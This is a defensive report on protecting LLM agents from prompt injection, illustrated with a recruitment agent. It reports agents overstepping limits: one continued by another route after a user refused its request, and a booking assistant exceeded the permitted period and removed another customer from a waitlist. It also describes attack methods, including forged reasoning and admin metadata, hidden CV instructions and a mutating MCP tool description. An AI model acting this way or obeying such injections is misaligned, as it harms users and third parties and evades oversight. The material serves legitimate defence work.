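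It is hard to get a model to apply the ranking to unfamiliar attacks. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested adaptive attacks on 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them. One of the defences was MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injected instructions. AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded against it 2% of the time, and an automated search raised this to 96%. Nasr and colleagues compare this with the history of image recognition, where training helped only if it included attacks optimised against the model during training.

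OpenAI's more recent training comes closer to that. OpenAI trained an attacking model, GPT-Red, against a varied group of defending models. GPT-Red earned a reward for a valid injection, and the defenders earned one for resisting it and finishing the user's task. One technique GPT-Red discovered was to imitate the target model's own reasoning, so that the target treats the attacker's plan as its own earlier decision. On a hard set of direct attacks of this type, GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%, while GPT-5.6, which trained on GPT-Red's attacks, resisted 95.9%.

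This large improvement shows that training can help. But OpenAI measured much of it with the same attacker that supplied the training material. On types of attack and task that Wallace and colleagues kept out of training, GPT-5.6's resistance ranged from just over 50% to 89%. They chose especially strong attacks for these tests, so ordinary attackers would succeed less often. They also acknowledge that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red missed.

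Ranking by source is also weak because the model has to infer the source from text. Many of Nasr and colleagues' successful injections imitated system messages. GPT-Red used a similar method against an AI agent that ran a real vending machine business in OpenAI's office. It invented metadata showing that a message came from a trusted administrator, and the agent cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50. Ranking instructions also offers little protection against text that contains no instructions, such as the earlier calendar note about Ms Okafor's email address.

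### Marking untrusted text

A developer who can't retrain the model can try to make clearer in the prompt where each piece of text comes from. Spotlighting puts markers around text so that the model can separate instructions from data. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the tool result, so that the model reads the request last.

Spotlighting and sandwiching need few resources and performed very well in older tests. Nasr and colleagues measured attack success rates as low as 1% with AgentDojo's fixed attacks. Their adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defenses, and human attackers found 265 working injections against spotlighting and 178 against sandwiching. One successful injection presented the attacker's actions as an access check that the agent had to complete before it could do what the user had asked. Repeating the user's request, as sandwiching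 does, doesn't help against such an injection, because the model treats the attacker's actions as part of fulfilling that request.

Sakib and colleagues found that these methods greatly reduced attacks through tool results but left much more exposure through tool descriptions.

### Filters that screen inputs

A filter is a separate model that reads incoming text and blocks or removes whatever it classifies as an attack. The recruitment agent's vendor could run one on every CV without changing the main model. Most filters are small classifiers trained on examples of attacks and harmless text.

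How well a filter appears to work can depend heavily on which attacks it is tested against. Ma and colleagues tested the filter PIGuard on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini. It blocked all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of AutoDojo's adaptive attacks succeeded. The success rate also rose with two other filters, from 12.6% to 33.4% with DataFilter and from 7.2% to 15.4% with a classifier from the company Protect AI. The attacker had no access to the filters and didn't know which one was running. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, a more resistant model, the success rate with PIGuard rose only to 4.6%.

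Nasr and colleagues' attacks succeeded more often, at 71% against PIGuard and over 90% against three other filters. Their attacker received the filter's confidence score after each attempt, which an outsider wouldn't normally get. Attacks on a deployed filter probably succeed at a rate closer to AutoDojo's, unless the vendor uses a public filter that attackers can download and practise on, as they can with several of these.

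Better training data may not be enough, because successful attacks can look like ordinary text. One example from Nasr and colleagues reads like an office notice saying that, under a new company policy, staff must log each rescheduled meeting by deleting a certain temporary file. Nothing in it is obviously malicious, and a classifier that blocked it would also block many real notices. As with the emailed login code, the filter would need access to the user's request.

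A defence called MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. It raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool calls, since those calls must have come from the data. Nasr and colleagues' attacks still succeeded 76% of the time without using any knowledge of the method. An attacker that knew how MELON worked added a line telling the model to ignore the injection if its task was only to summarise a file, which raised the rate to 95%.

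Filters also work better when the user's request is precise. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, Ma and colleagues' attacks succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user had specified the action and all its details, but 54.2% when the user had told the agent to do whatever a document said. When the request is open-ended, an injection can look like one of the tasks the user wanted done. A recruiter who asks the agent to "deal with the replies in the inbox" is therefore taking a bigger risk than one who asks it to book Ms Okafor's interview with Mr Keller.

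### False alarms, lost work and the case for keeping filters

Filters that block too much make agents worse at ordinary tasks. In Ma and colleagues' tests, PIGuard and the Protect AI classifier reduced agents' completion rate on these tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed harmless content that the agents needed. This happened without any attack, so the reduction would be permanent. For a high-risk system, it is also a legal problem because Article 15 requires accuracy.

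Hashmi and colleagues trained a detector on two collections of attacks and then tested it on 339 harmless texts that contain suspicious words. It wrongly flagged 65.2% of them. After they added similar harmless texts to the training data, the rate fell to 0.6%, with only a small loss in detecting attacks from one of the collections. Ordinary CVs would set off fewer false alarms than texts chosen to look suspicious, but some honest ones would be at particular risk, such as the CV of a security engineer who lists "prompt injection testing" as a skill.

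When attacks are rare, even a filter with a low false alarm rate can flag more harmless inputs than attacks. Suppose 10,000 people apply for a job and 20 of their CVs contain a hidden instruction. A filter with a false alarm rate of 0.6% would flag about 60 honest applicants. Even if it also caught all 20 attacks, three out of four flagged CVs would be honest. An agent that silently rejected every flagged CV would treat those 60 people unfairly because of their wording.

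Filters also become outdated. Hashmi and colleagues used submissions from a two-phase public challenge in which participants attacked an email assistant. They trained a detector to predict which submissions would make the assistant call a tool. On a random sample of the same data, it scored 0.527 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed attacks and false alarms. When they trained it on the first phase and tested it on the second, the score fell to 0.077. A vendor that tests its filter on a random portion of its own training data could easily miss this drop.

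Filters are still worth having. AutoDojo's attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 28.0% of the time with PIGuard, which is a useful reduction even though more than a quarter still succeeded. The safeguards around Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the success rate after 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. Nasr and colleagues consider filters useful but limited because they stop unsophisticated attacks. Their tests measured whether a determined attacker with plenty of computing power could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. Most people who hide an instruction in a CV will have copied it from somewhere, so their attacks are probably unsophisticated. A filter that forces an attacker to make fifty attempts instead of one also gives the vendor more chances to detect the attack.

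How sensitive the filter can be depends on what happens after an alarm. If the recruitment agent sets a flagged CV aside for a recruiter to read, a false alarm takes up a few minutes of the recruiter's time and the applicant stays in the running. The vendor can then use a more sensitive filter than it could if the software deleted the CV. The filter doesn't justify giving the agent wider permissions, because an attacker who got past it could then do more damage.

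## What can be enforced outside the model?

A developer can write "Do not delete files" in an agent's system prompt. The model will usually comply, but a persuasive enough document in its context can override the instruction. If the developer instead leaves the delete function out of the application, the model can still generate a delete call, but no code exists to carry it out. This restriction holds however badly an attacker has misled the model.

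Leaving a function out of an agent's tools only helps if no other tool can do the same thing. An agent that may run any command on a computer can delete files without a tool called "delete". Developers can confine such an agent to a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and networks. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because each new capability needs configuring.

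The recruitment agent cannot delete records or run commands, but it must send email. When the job requires a tool, developers can put a check in ordinary code between the model's request and its execution. Security engineers call this a reference monitor. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to the 1970s and gives three requirements: the monitor must check every access, resist tampering by attackers, and be small enough for people to verify. The paper compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older attack in which users typed commands into database queries. Developers solved that problem by setting the structure of a query before inserting the user's text. Natural language has no grammar that separates commands from data, so this solution doesn't work inside a model.

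### Allow-lists and argument checks

The simplest monitor is a list of permitted tools. It takes almost no resources to run and stops an attacker from using tools that the agent never needs, but it does little to prevent misuse of the permitted tools. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if the agent may send email, an injected instruction can still make it send out sensitive data in a plausible message.

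Argument checks go further by restricting what a permitted call may contain, but they are easy to write badly. If the code accepts any address that ends in "employer.example", an attacker can pass by registering "fake-employer.example". *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) collected 33 working attack variants, many of which used tricks of this kind. A tool allow-list would have let through 27 of the variants, simple argument checks 18, hardened argument checks 6, and permissions tied to the user's particular request 1.

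The evaluation also included attacks on agents built on two small open models. With Qwen2.5-7B, the attacker reached the goal in 86% of cases without a defence, 67% with the allow-list, about 21% with either simple or hardened argument checks, and 8% with permissions tied to the request. The hardened checks did no better than the simple ones because these attacks didn't disguise their arguments. A vendor that tests only with undisguised attacks would therefore not notice that its checks are weak.

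### A policy for each task

A fixed rule has to suit every task that the agent might receive, so it tends to be loose. Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a system that writes a new policy for each request. A policy is a list of rules, each of which allows or forbids one tool under certain conditions on its arguments. Suppose the recruiter has asked the agent to invite the five strongest applicants and has confirmed the shortlist. A policy in this style might then be:

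```
allow read_cv            if applicant applied for open_vacancy
allow search_applicants  if vacancy == open_vacancy
allow find_free_slots    if interviewer is on the panel
allow send_email         if to is an address on the shortlist

function check(call):
    if a forbid rule for call.tool matches call.arguments: block
    if an allow rule for call.tool matches call.arguments: run
    otherwise: block
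```

The hidden sentence in the attacker's CV instructs the agent to email the other applicants' details to the attacker. If the model follows this instruction and writes the call, `check` blocks the email because the attacker's address isn't on the shortlist. It also blocks a search of other vacancies. An attacker on the shortlist still receives the email, because the rule doesn't cover its content.

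Nobody could write such rules by hand for every request, so in Progent a language model drafts them from the request and the list of tools, before it sees any outside text. The agent may then discover that it needs more permissions, and the model can propose an update after a tool returns its result. If A(P) is the set of tool calls that policy P allows, the code adopts a new policy P′ automatically only when:

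A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

A policy update is an expansion, and needs approval, if the new policy allows a call that the old one blocked. A solver, which is a program for deciding logical questions, compares the two policies. Adding five email addresses to the recruitment agent's policy would be an expansion, so the recruiter has to confirm the shortlist.

With GPT-4o on the AgentDojo benchmark, Progent reduced attack success from 39.9% to 1.0%, and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. On the ASB benchmark, attack success fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, Shi and colleagues automatically approved every policy expansion to imitate a careless user, so the safeguard against expansion had no effect on these results. They mainly show that GPT-4o wrote good policies and was rarely fooled into widening them. When a security-conscious person reviewed the policies instead, no attack on AgentDojo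 succeeded. Only 6% of policy updates were expansions, so there was little to review.

The automatic updates are still a weak point. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes that they depend on a model filtering malicious instructions out of tool results, which the agent itself can't do reliably.

#### The adaptive test of June 2026

Narisetty and colleagues at LaunchSafe, which develops security tools for agents, tested this weak point with an adaptive attack. Their injection described the malicious action as a routine step that somebody had already authorised, so that the policy-writing model might permit it. They used Qwen2.5-7B as both the agent and the policy writer, took eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo suites, and ran the test three times. Mean attack success fell from 25.8% without Progent to 4.2% with it. The adaptive attack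 succeeded 2.6% of the time, no better than the standard one.

This is a good sign for Progent, especially since adaptive attacks had broken most of the filters and training methods they were tested on, but the test was mild. The attack was a single hand-written template, and Narisetty and colleagues suspect that its gentle wording also made the agent less likely to obey. They didn't use automated search to improve the attack or try one that uses only calls the policy already allows. In one of the three suites, no attack succeeded even without a defence, so the averages depend on the banking and Slack tasks. Across those two suites, attack success fell from about 39% to about 6%.

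The test also showed a drawback that hadn't appeared with GPT-4o. Under attack, the agent completed 45.2% of its tasks without Progent but only 27.1% with it, and each task took about 15 times as many model calls. A small model probably writes worse policies, so a vendor shouldn't assume it can save money by using one to write them.

### Keeping the planner away from untrusted text

In Progent, the model that writes the tool calls also reads the CVs. A stricter design, which Willison proposed in 2023, divides the work between two models. A planning model sees the user's request and can call tools, but doesn't read untrusted text. A quarantined model reads that text and has no tools. The application stores the quarantined model's answers in variables, which the planning model can pass to a tool by name without seeing their contents.

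*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) examines which tasks this allows. If a user asks the agent to summarize three emails and send the summary to a colleague, the planner can have the quarantined model write the summary and then send the variable that holds it. An instruction hidden in one of the emails might spoil the summary, but it can't make the agent send a second email.

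Enforcement is harder if the user wants a calendar event only when one of the emails asks for a meeting, because the planner then needs information from the emails before it can choose an action. Costa and colleagues handle this by restricting the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker can still cause a wrong answer, but can't use that single bit to pass a new instruction to the planner.

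In the recruitment agent, the quarantined model would reduce each CV to fixed fields, as suggested earlier, and ordinary code could then rank the applicants. A sentence hidden in a CV could still cause the model to record twenty years of experience instead of two.

CaMeL, another design from 2025, has the planning model write the whole plan as a short program before the agent reads anything untrusted. A special interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call. This gives strong control over the order of steps, but developers have to rebuild their agent around the interpreter. Progent, by contrast, can run as a proxy in front of an existing agent.

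### Tracking where data came from

Even when the two models are separated, the planner could still send a variable to the wrong person. CaMeL and FIDES, the system that Costa and colleagues built, therefore attach labels to data and check them before each sensitive call. This is often called taint tracking, because anything the agent derives from untrusted data also becomes untrusted, or tainted.

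A value in FIDES has two labels. One records whether its source is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. When the agent combines two values, only people who may read both of them may read the result:

readers(a + b) = readers(a) ∩ readers(b)

A rule for `send_email` could use both labels:

```
# call.context = everything the planner had read when it wrote the call

function may_send(call):
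    if call.context or call.to is untrusted: block
    if call.to is not in readers(call.body): block
    otherwise: run
```

Suppose the vendor labels each applicant's record as readable by the recruiter and by that applicant. The attacker is now on the shortlist, so the earlier policy would allow the email. The email also passes the check in the first line of `may_send`, because the planner hasn't read the CVs and the recruiter has confirmed the recipients. But the body contains Ms Okafor's details, which the attacker may not read, so the second line blocks the email. An invitation that contains only the attacker's own details would still go out.

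Labelling data well takes work, because the vendor has to label Mr Keller's free times as readable by candidates, or the agent couldn't invite anyone, but restrict his meeting titles to staff. According to Narisetty and colleagues, the released version of FIDES treats data with a missing label as trusted. Treating such data as untrusted would be safer, because a mistake by the vendor would then block a legitimate call instead of permitting an attack.

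The labels also cover only data that the agent copies, but its actions can reveal information too. An applicant who receives an invitation learns that they ranked in the top five, which depends on every other applicant's CV. Costa and colleagues accept such leaks because preventing them would block nearly every outgoing call once the agent had read anything confidential. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this kind in their own system.

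In tests with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and none against FIDES. With the rules switched off, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES, so hiding text in variables was not enough. But the result of zero depends on nearly perfect labels. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it, and a vendor has no list of the fields that untried attacks will use.

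FIDES also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed when it was not under attack, from an average of 84% across the four suites to 50%. The drop was largest in the banking and Slack suites, where more than 40% of tasks require the agent to read something before it can decide what to do. A better model reduces the drop. In the travel suite, the agent with FIDES completed 41% of tasks using GPT-4o and 68% using o1, a reasoning model that handled the variables better.

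CaMeL's effect on agent performance varies a good deal between tests. Narisetty and colleagues relate that its developers reported it completed 77% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Li and colleagues found a much larger drop with Qwen3-max, from 66.3% to 43.1%, and CaMeL took about 13 times as long as an undefended agent. They were comparing CaMeL with their own system, but they also used a different model, and CaMeL depends heavily on how well the model writes programs.

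### Tying each argument to its source

Li and colleagues published ToolFence in September 2026 and revised it in November. They designed it to give similar protection with less overhead. It keeps the ordinary agent loop, so the model that calls the tools still reads untrusted text, but code checks where each sensitive argument came from. A separate model drafts the permissions from the user's request. For each argument, it specifies whether the value must appear in the request, must come from a particular tool's output, or is up to the agent. It also limits how many times the agent may use the permission. In the earlier bill-payment example, the code allows only one payment, and only to the account named in the bill.

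If the agent needs a permission that the draft left out, another model reviews the request. In a test with Llama 3.3 70B on ASB, the agent completed 44.3% of tasks under attack with this review and 35.8% without it, fewer than with no defence. The argument checks provided most of the security. When Li and colleagues removed them, attack success rose from 5.1% to 24.0%.

The table compares the main results without and with each defence. Only the CaMeL and ToolFence rows can be compared with each other, because they come from the same test. The other tests used different models, attacks and tasks.

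| Defence and source | Model and test | Attack success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions tied to the request (Aljumaily and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, 13 tasks of their own | 86% → 8% | 99% → 99% |
| Progent (Shi and colleagues) | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same |
| Progent (Narisetty and colleagues) | Qwen2.5-7B, part of AgentDojo | 25.8% → 4.2% | 45.2% → 27.1% (under attack) |
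| FIDES (Costa and colleagues) | GPT-4o, AgentDojo | 152 attacks → 0 | 84% → 50% |
| CaMeL (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 43.1% |
| ToolFence (Li and colleagues) | Qwen3-max, AgentDojo | 21.2% → 0% | 66.3% → 64.3% |

ToolFence looks best on this evidence, since it lowers task success by only two points and multiplies running time by 1.63. But nobody has yet tested it with an attack optimised against it specifically, as researchers did with the filters.

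### What still gets through

In Aljumaily and colleagues' tests with real models, every attack that got past the permissions tied to the request involved the same task. The user asked for a report on a pressure reading, and the injected text made the agent write a false one. The agent had permission to write the report, so the monitor allowed the call.

The recruitment agent has the same weakness. If a CV causes the quarantined model to output twenty years of experience falsely, the attacker gets an interview that should have gone to someone else. Every call is legitimate, and no data leaks. Article 15 still applies, so the vendor needs another defence, such as comparing the extracted fields with the CV text visible to a person.

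Attackers can also build a harmful action out of steps that each look necessary. In the AgentLAB benchmark, they spread an instruction over several records that the agent reads during a long task. ToolFence reduced these attacks' success rate on Qwen3-max from 76.3% to 29.4%. Li and colleagues found that the reviewing model sometimes granted overly broad permissions because the malicious step looked like part of the task.

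Checking where a value came from doesn't help if someone has already deceived the user. In one AgentDojo task, the user's request identifies the attacker's account as a new landlord's. ToolFence accepted the payment because the account number came from the user.

Policies can also be wrong or incomplete. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a model that always obeys the attacker and rated the worst resulting action from 0 to 10. The average was 0.69 with a complete policy, 1.62 when each rule had a 20% chance of being missing, and 3.21 when the chance was 40%. Even 0.69 somewhat understates the risk in practice, because their complete policy allowed exactly the actions that their test counted as authorised, while a real vendor has to work out what each request authorises.

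Leaving permission policies to users seems to work poorly. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) compared participants who wrote policies in advance with participants who approved actions one at a time. Among the first 94 participants, the policy writers blocked 25 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the others did. A recruiter is unlikely to write a better policy, so the vendor should supply one.

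Some tasks require the agent to follow instructions in untrusted text. In many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed, the agent has to read a file and do what it says, and FIDES blocked these tasks as intended. If a recruiter asks the agent to "deal with the replies in the inbox", code can't tell from a reply's source alone whether the agent should act on it. The vendor can refuse such requests, limit the replies to a few outcomes such as "accepts" or "wants another date", or ask the recruiter to decide.

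### Asking a person to approve a call

A person can judge things that code can't, such as whether a change of interview date makes sense. But Anthropic's post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users of the company's coding agent accept 97% of permission prompts. Most of the prompts concern safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that users are careless.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a blog that relays Anthropic's results, reports that testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A model that Anthropic uses to screen commands blocked 89%. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison because it was promoting a feature that includes the screening model. People did better in the experiment on permission policies, where those who approved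 each action accepted 40.3% of the overreaching actions they saw. Even that rate would be far too high if approval were the only protection for applicants' files.

People approve bad actions partly because the prompts don't tell them enough. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents harming users' files and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had switched to automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it allows any code in the file to run. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most prompts in real products show only the raw command on a single line.

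*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that users may repeatedly approve an agent's requests out of habit, fatigue or pressure to deliver. A vendor therefore shouldn't take repeated approval as a sign that users trust the agent and want fewer checks. Refusing a request doesn't always stop the agent. One interviewee turned down several requests, but the agent continued by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still staying within the limit.

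Aljumaily and colleagues simulated combining approval and taint tracking with a policy. With no policy in code, a compromised model that kept requesting approval always got a severe action approved eventually. Allowing only one approval request per task reduced this to 17%. Approval worked much better behind permissions tied to the request. Asking a person about calls that the policy allowed, when the agent had read untrusted data, reduced the average harm from 0.69 to 0.26. The real benefit could be much smaller, because the simulated reviewer starts out catching 90% of bad calls, while Anthropic's testers caught 13.6%.

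It makes sense for the recruitment agent to ask the recruiter to confirm the shortlist once, not each email. According to Hyrax, Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only about 3% of individual prompts. They may be reading the plans more carefully, although a plan also gives them more to disagree with. After that, the agent could send standard invitations without asking, and show the recruiter the recipient and full text of any email that departs from the template. The check on who may read the body should run for both kinds of email, so that a tired recruiter who clicks "approve" can't send Ms Okafor's file to another applicant.

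## How should credentials and connections to services be secured?

Someone who steals an agent's token can call a service directly, bypassing the model and the code that checks its tool calls. The harm depends on the credential and on what the receiving service checks. Most practices that limit this harm are older than AI agents and work the same way whether the caller is a thief or a manipulated model.

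### Whose identity the agent uses

An agent can call a service from its own account, with permission a user has delegated to it, or with a key it shares with other programs.

| Identity | What the service can tell | What a thief gains | How to cut off access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own account | Which agent called, but not for whom | Everything the agent may do for any user | Disable the account, which stops the agent for everyone |
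| User's delegated permission | Which user consented, and to which application | What that user let the agent do | Revoke that user's grant |
| Shared key | Only that the caller has the key | Everything the key opens | Replace the key in every program that uses it |

Suppose the employer has 40 open vacancies and each recruiter handles three. The recruitment agent's database account covers all 40, so whoever steals its password can read every applicant's answers. A stolen token delegated by one recruiter would expose only that recruiter's three vacancies. But a delegated token gives the agent all of the user's access unless the token sets its own limit. The head of HR can probably read everything, so without such a limit, an agent acting for them could too.

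Some tasks, such as sending interview reminders at six in the morning, run without a user. For these, the agent needs its own account, which it can use through OAuth's client credentials grant.

The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), co-written with cyber agencies in the US, the UK, Canada and New Zealand, recommends giving every agent its own identity with its own keys or certificates. It also recommends that services refuse any agent that isn't on a register. The guidance warns that attackers can steal keys that are poorly protected, shared between agents or never changed. One of its examples of excessive access is a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings when it needs only those of the user who asked.

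A single token can carry both the agent's identity and the user's. The OAuth standard for token exchange, RFC 8693, distinguishes impersonation, where the token identifies only the user to the service, from delegation, where it also names the program acting for the user. Delegation suits agents better because it helps an employer find out, for example, whether a recruiter or the recruiter's agent opened 300 applicants' files overnight.

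### A delegated call, step by step

Suppose a recruiter connects the agent to the calendar company's remote MCP server. The *Authorization* page in the Model Context Protocol's 28 July 2026 revision describes how the agent's client gets a token. The last two steps below happen behind the MCP server.

1. The client calls the MCP server without a token. The server refuses. Its reply leads the client to the authorisation server, which issues tokens, and should name the scope that the call needs, for example `freebusy:read`.
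2. The client opens the recruiter's browser at the authorisation server. The request names the scope and, in a field called `resource`, the one MCP server where the client will use the token. It also includes a scrambled version of a secret that the client has just generated.
3. The recruiter logs in and consents. The authorisation server sends a one-time code to an address that the application registered beforehand.
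4. The client checks that the code came from the authorisation server it chose, if the reply identifies its sender. It then exchanges the code and the unscrambled secret for an access token. Someone who intercepted only the code couldn't do this.
5. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token is valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this MCP server.
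6. The MCP server gets a second token and uses it to call the calendar API.
7. The calendar API checks whether this recruiter may see Mr Keller's free times, and answers.

The token from step 4 might contain:

```
user:      recruiter-17
actor:     recruitment-agent
audience:  https://calendar.example/mcp
scope:     freebusy:read
expires:   10 minutes after issue
```

A thief could use this token for at most ten minutes, on only one server, to see when people are free. They couldn't read meeting titles or use the token with the mail provider.

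Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the MCP server from forwarding the recruiter's token in step 6, although that would be simpler: a server "MUST NOT pass through the token it received from the MCP client". Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* gives the reasons. If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one can use it at the others. The calendar API's logs may also show the wrong caller, and someone with a stolen token can use the MCP server as a relay to take data out.

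Token exchange solves this problem where one organisation runs both services. The MCP server sends the recruiter's token to the authorisation server and receives a new one that still names the recruiter but works only at the calendar API. The new token can also have a narrower scope. Each further service can repeat the exchange, so no service holds a token that gives access to the whole chain.

An attacker can bypass the recruiter's consent even if every token is correct. Some MCP servers use one fixed identity at a third-party service for all their clients. The service may store a browser cookie showing that the recruiter has approved this identity. An attacker can then register a malicious client with the MCP server and send the recruiter a link. When the recruiter opens it, the third-party service detects the cookie and skips the consent screen, and the MCP server sends the attacker a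 code that can be exchanged for a token. To prevent this, the specification requires such servers to show their own consent page for each new client before they contact the third party.

#### What the specification leaves open

*The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) says that the July revision of the MCP specification turned lessons from confused-deputy failures and tokens used at the wrong service into firm requirements. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that the revision introduced no fundamentally new authorisation concepts, which is reassuring because security teams already know how to run OAuth. But the specification still leaves several important decisions to developers.

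Authorisation is optional in MCP. A local server should take its credentials from the machine's settings instead of using the flow above. In practice, these are often keys with no expiry date.

The specification recommends but does not require that access tokens be short-lived. Short lifetimes help less if the thief gets the refresh token, a longer-lasting credential that a client uses to get new access tokens. For clients that can't keep a secret, such as apps on a user's computer, authorisation servers must replace the refresh token at each use. If a thief and the real client both try to use the same refresh token, the second attempt reveals the theft.

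Scopes also tend to grow. When a call needs a scope that the token lacks, the specification tells the client to request a new token for:

new scopes = scopes requested so far ∪ scopes needed now

Under MCP's rule, once the recruiter lets the agent create a calendar event, every later token can include that permission, even for a task that only looks up free times. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance instead recommends revoking extra rights as soon as a sub-task ends. MCP's rule spares users repeated consent screens, but the Australian advice is safer for an agent that reads text from strangers. The vendor can follow it by keeping separate tokens for reading and writing, and deleting the write token after use.

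A client may even start with more access than it needs. If the server doesn't name a scope in step 1, the client requests every scope the server lists. According to MCP's documentation, this list should contain only the minimum for basic use, and publishing all possible scopes is a common mistake. A vendor should therefore read the consent screen of each server it supports, and set the scopes itself where it can.

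MCP's access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends a fresh cryptographic proof before every privileged call, which MCP does not require. OAuth has an extension for this, DPoP, in which the client signs each request with a private key, so a thief would need both the token and the key.

### Services on the employer's own network

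The applicant database and the document store are on the employer's network, where older systems often accept requests from any caller that can reach them. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, advises defenders to treat every environment as potentially compromised. It also recommends adopting zero-trust segmentation faster, which means dividing a network into small parts and requiring callers to prove their identity even when they are already inside the network.

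For the recruitment agent, segmentation could mean its machine can connect only to the applicant database, the document store and one outgoing proxy. An attacker who took over the machine couldn't reach payroll from there, even with a valid payroll password.

The agent and the database should then authenticate each other. The Australian guidance recommends mutual TLS for all calls from agents to services. In mutual TLS, both sides present certificates before exchanging data, so the database can verify that the caller is the recruitment agent, and the agent can verify that it has reached the real database. Mutual TLS doesn't show which recruiter made the request, so the agent also has to send a token that identifies the recruiter.

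The database can then limit each call to what the agent, the user and the token all allow:

allowed records = agent's records ∩ user's records ∩ token's records

In the earlier example, the agent's account covers 40 vacancies and the recruiter handles three. If the token covered only the vacancy the recruiter has open, the database would return applicants for that vacancy and reject calls for any other, even if the vendor's own policy had a gap.

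The service has to make this check on every request. In a scenario from the Australian guidance, a customer support agent checks permissions only when it starts and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who has compromised a scheduling component can then use account functions that should have required a new check, and can move on to the billing and refund agents because nothing separates the agents from one another. For the recruitment agent, checking every request also means that a recruiter who leaves the team loses access immediately rather than when the token expires.

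A token's scope doesn't replace this check. According to MCP's documentation, a common mistake is to treat a token's scopes as sufficient without authorisation logic on the server. A scope such as `applicants:read` defines what kind of action the caller may take, but usually not on whose records.

An incident in August 2026 may show what happens without such a check. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) describes a news report that an AI assistant, asked to book gym classes, booked them beyond the permitted period and removed another customer from a waiting list. The assistant couldn't undo the removal. The agency treats this as an agent pursuing its goal in an unintended way. But if the assistant was using its owner's account, the booking system should also have refused to change another customer's place.

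### Third-party platforms and MCP servers

A vendor can choose which services to connect, decide what they receive, and notice when they change, but it can't add checks inside the calendar company's systems.

#### Vetting and pinning

In *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) recommends choosing maintained projects and applying the strictest available code audit to MCP servers. It notes that the MCP project lists many popular servers as no longer maintained. It also recommends keeping an inventory of MCP servers and their versions, and scanning the network for unapproved servers.

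Version pinning means installing one exact version of a package and changing it only on purpose. It protects against a package that turns malicious in an update, as long as someone reads the changes before updating. The Australian Signals Directorate similarly recommends an allow-list of tools and versions that the organisation regularly verifies.

A signed package lets the vendor check that the file came from the holder of a particular key and that nobody has altered it since. The signature doesn't show that the code is harmless, or that the key's holder is the company named on the package. The vendor has to confirm the holder's identity separately, for instance by following a link from the company's own website.

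The vendor can't pin the code of a remote server, because the server's owner can change it at any time. But it can pin what the agent sees:

```
at review:   approved[tool] = hash(description, schema)

before use:  if hash(description, schema) != approved[tool]:
                 disable the tool and alert the vendor
```

A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if the text does. This check would have caught the rewritten description of `find_free_slots` in the earlier example of a break-in at the calendar company. The NSA describes another attack it would have caught, which researchers demonstrated on an MCP server for WhatsApp. They connected a second, malicious server to the same agent. Its tool description was harmless at installation, but after the second use it changed to an instruction that made the agent expose WhatsApp messages. The NSA says many MCP products let an approved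 server change its capabilities without asking the user again.

The hash can't reveal a server that starts copying data without changing its description. The NSA therefore prefers a local server for private data. But a local server has the user's own permissions, so it is the better choice for applicants' files only if the vendor also confines it to a sandbox with access to only the folders and network addresses it needs.

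#### Outbound allow-lists, rate limits and revocation

An outbound allow-list specifies which addresses the agent's machine may contact. The NSA recommends enforcing it with a filtering proxy. The proxy would stop a manipulated tool from sending files to an unknown website, but not from misusing a permitted one, as happened with the Teams service in the EchoLeak attack.

The proxy should block internal addresses too. In step 1 of the delegated call, the MCP server sends the client an address where it can look for the authorisation server. A malicious server can send an internal address instead, such as the one from which cloud machines fetch their credentials. A client that follows the address without checking it may leak details from the response to the malicious server.

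Rate limits cap how much anyone can take before somebody notices. If a token allows at most r records per hour and t hours pass before someone revokes it, then:

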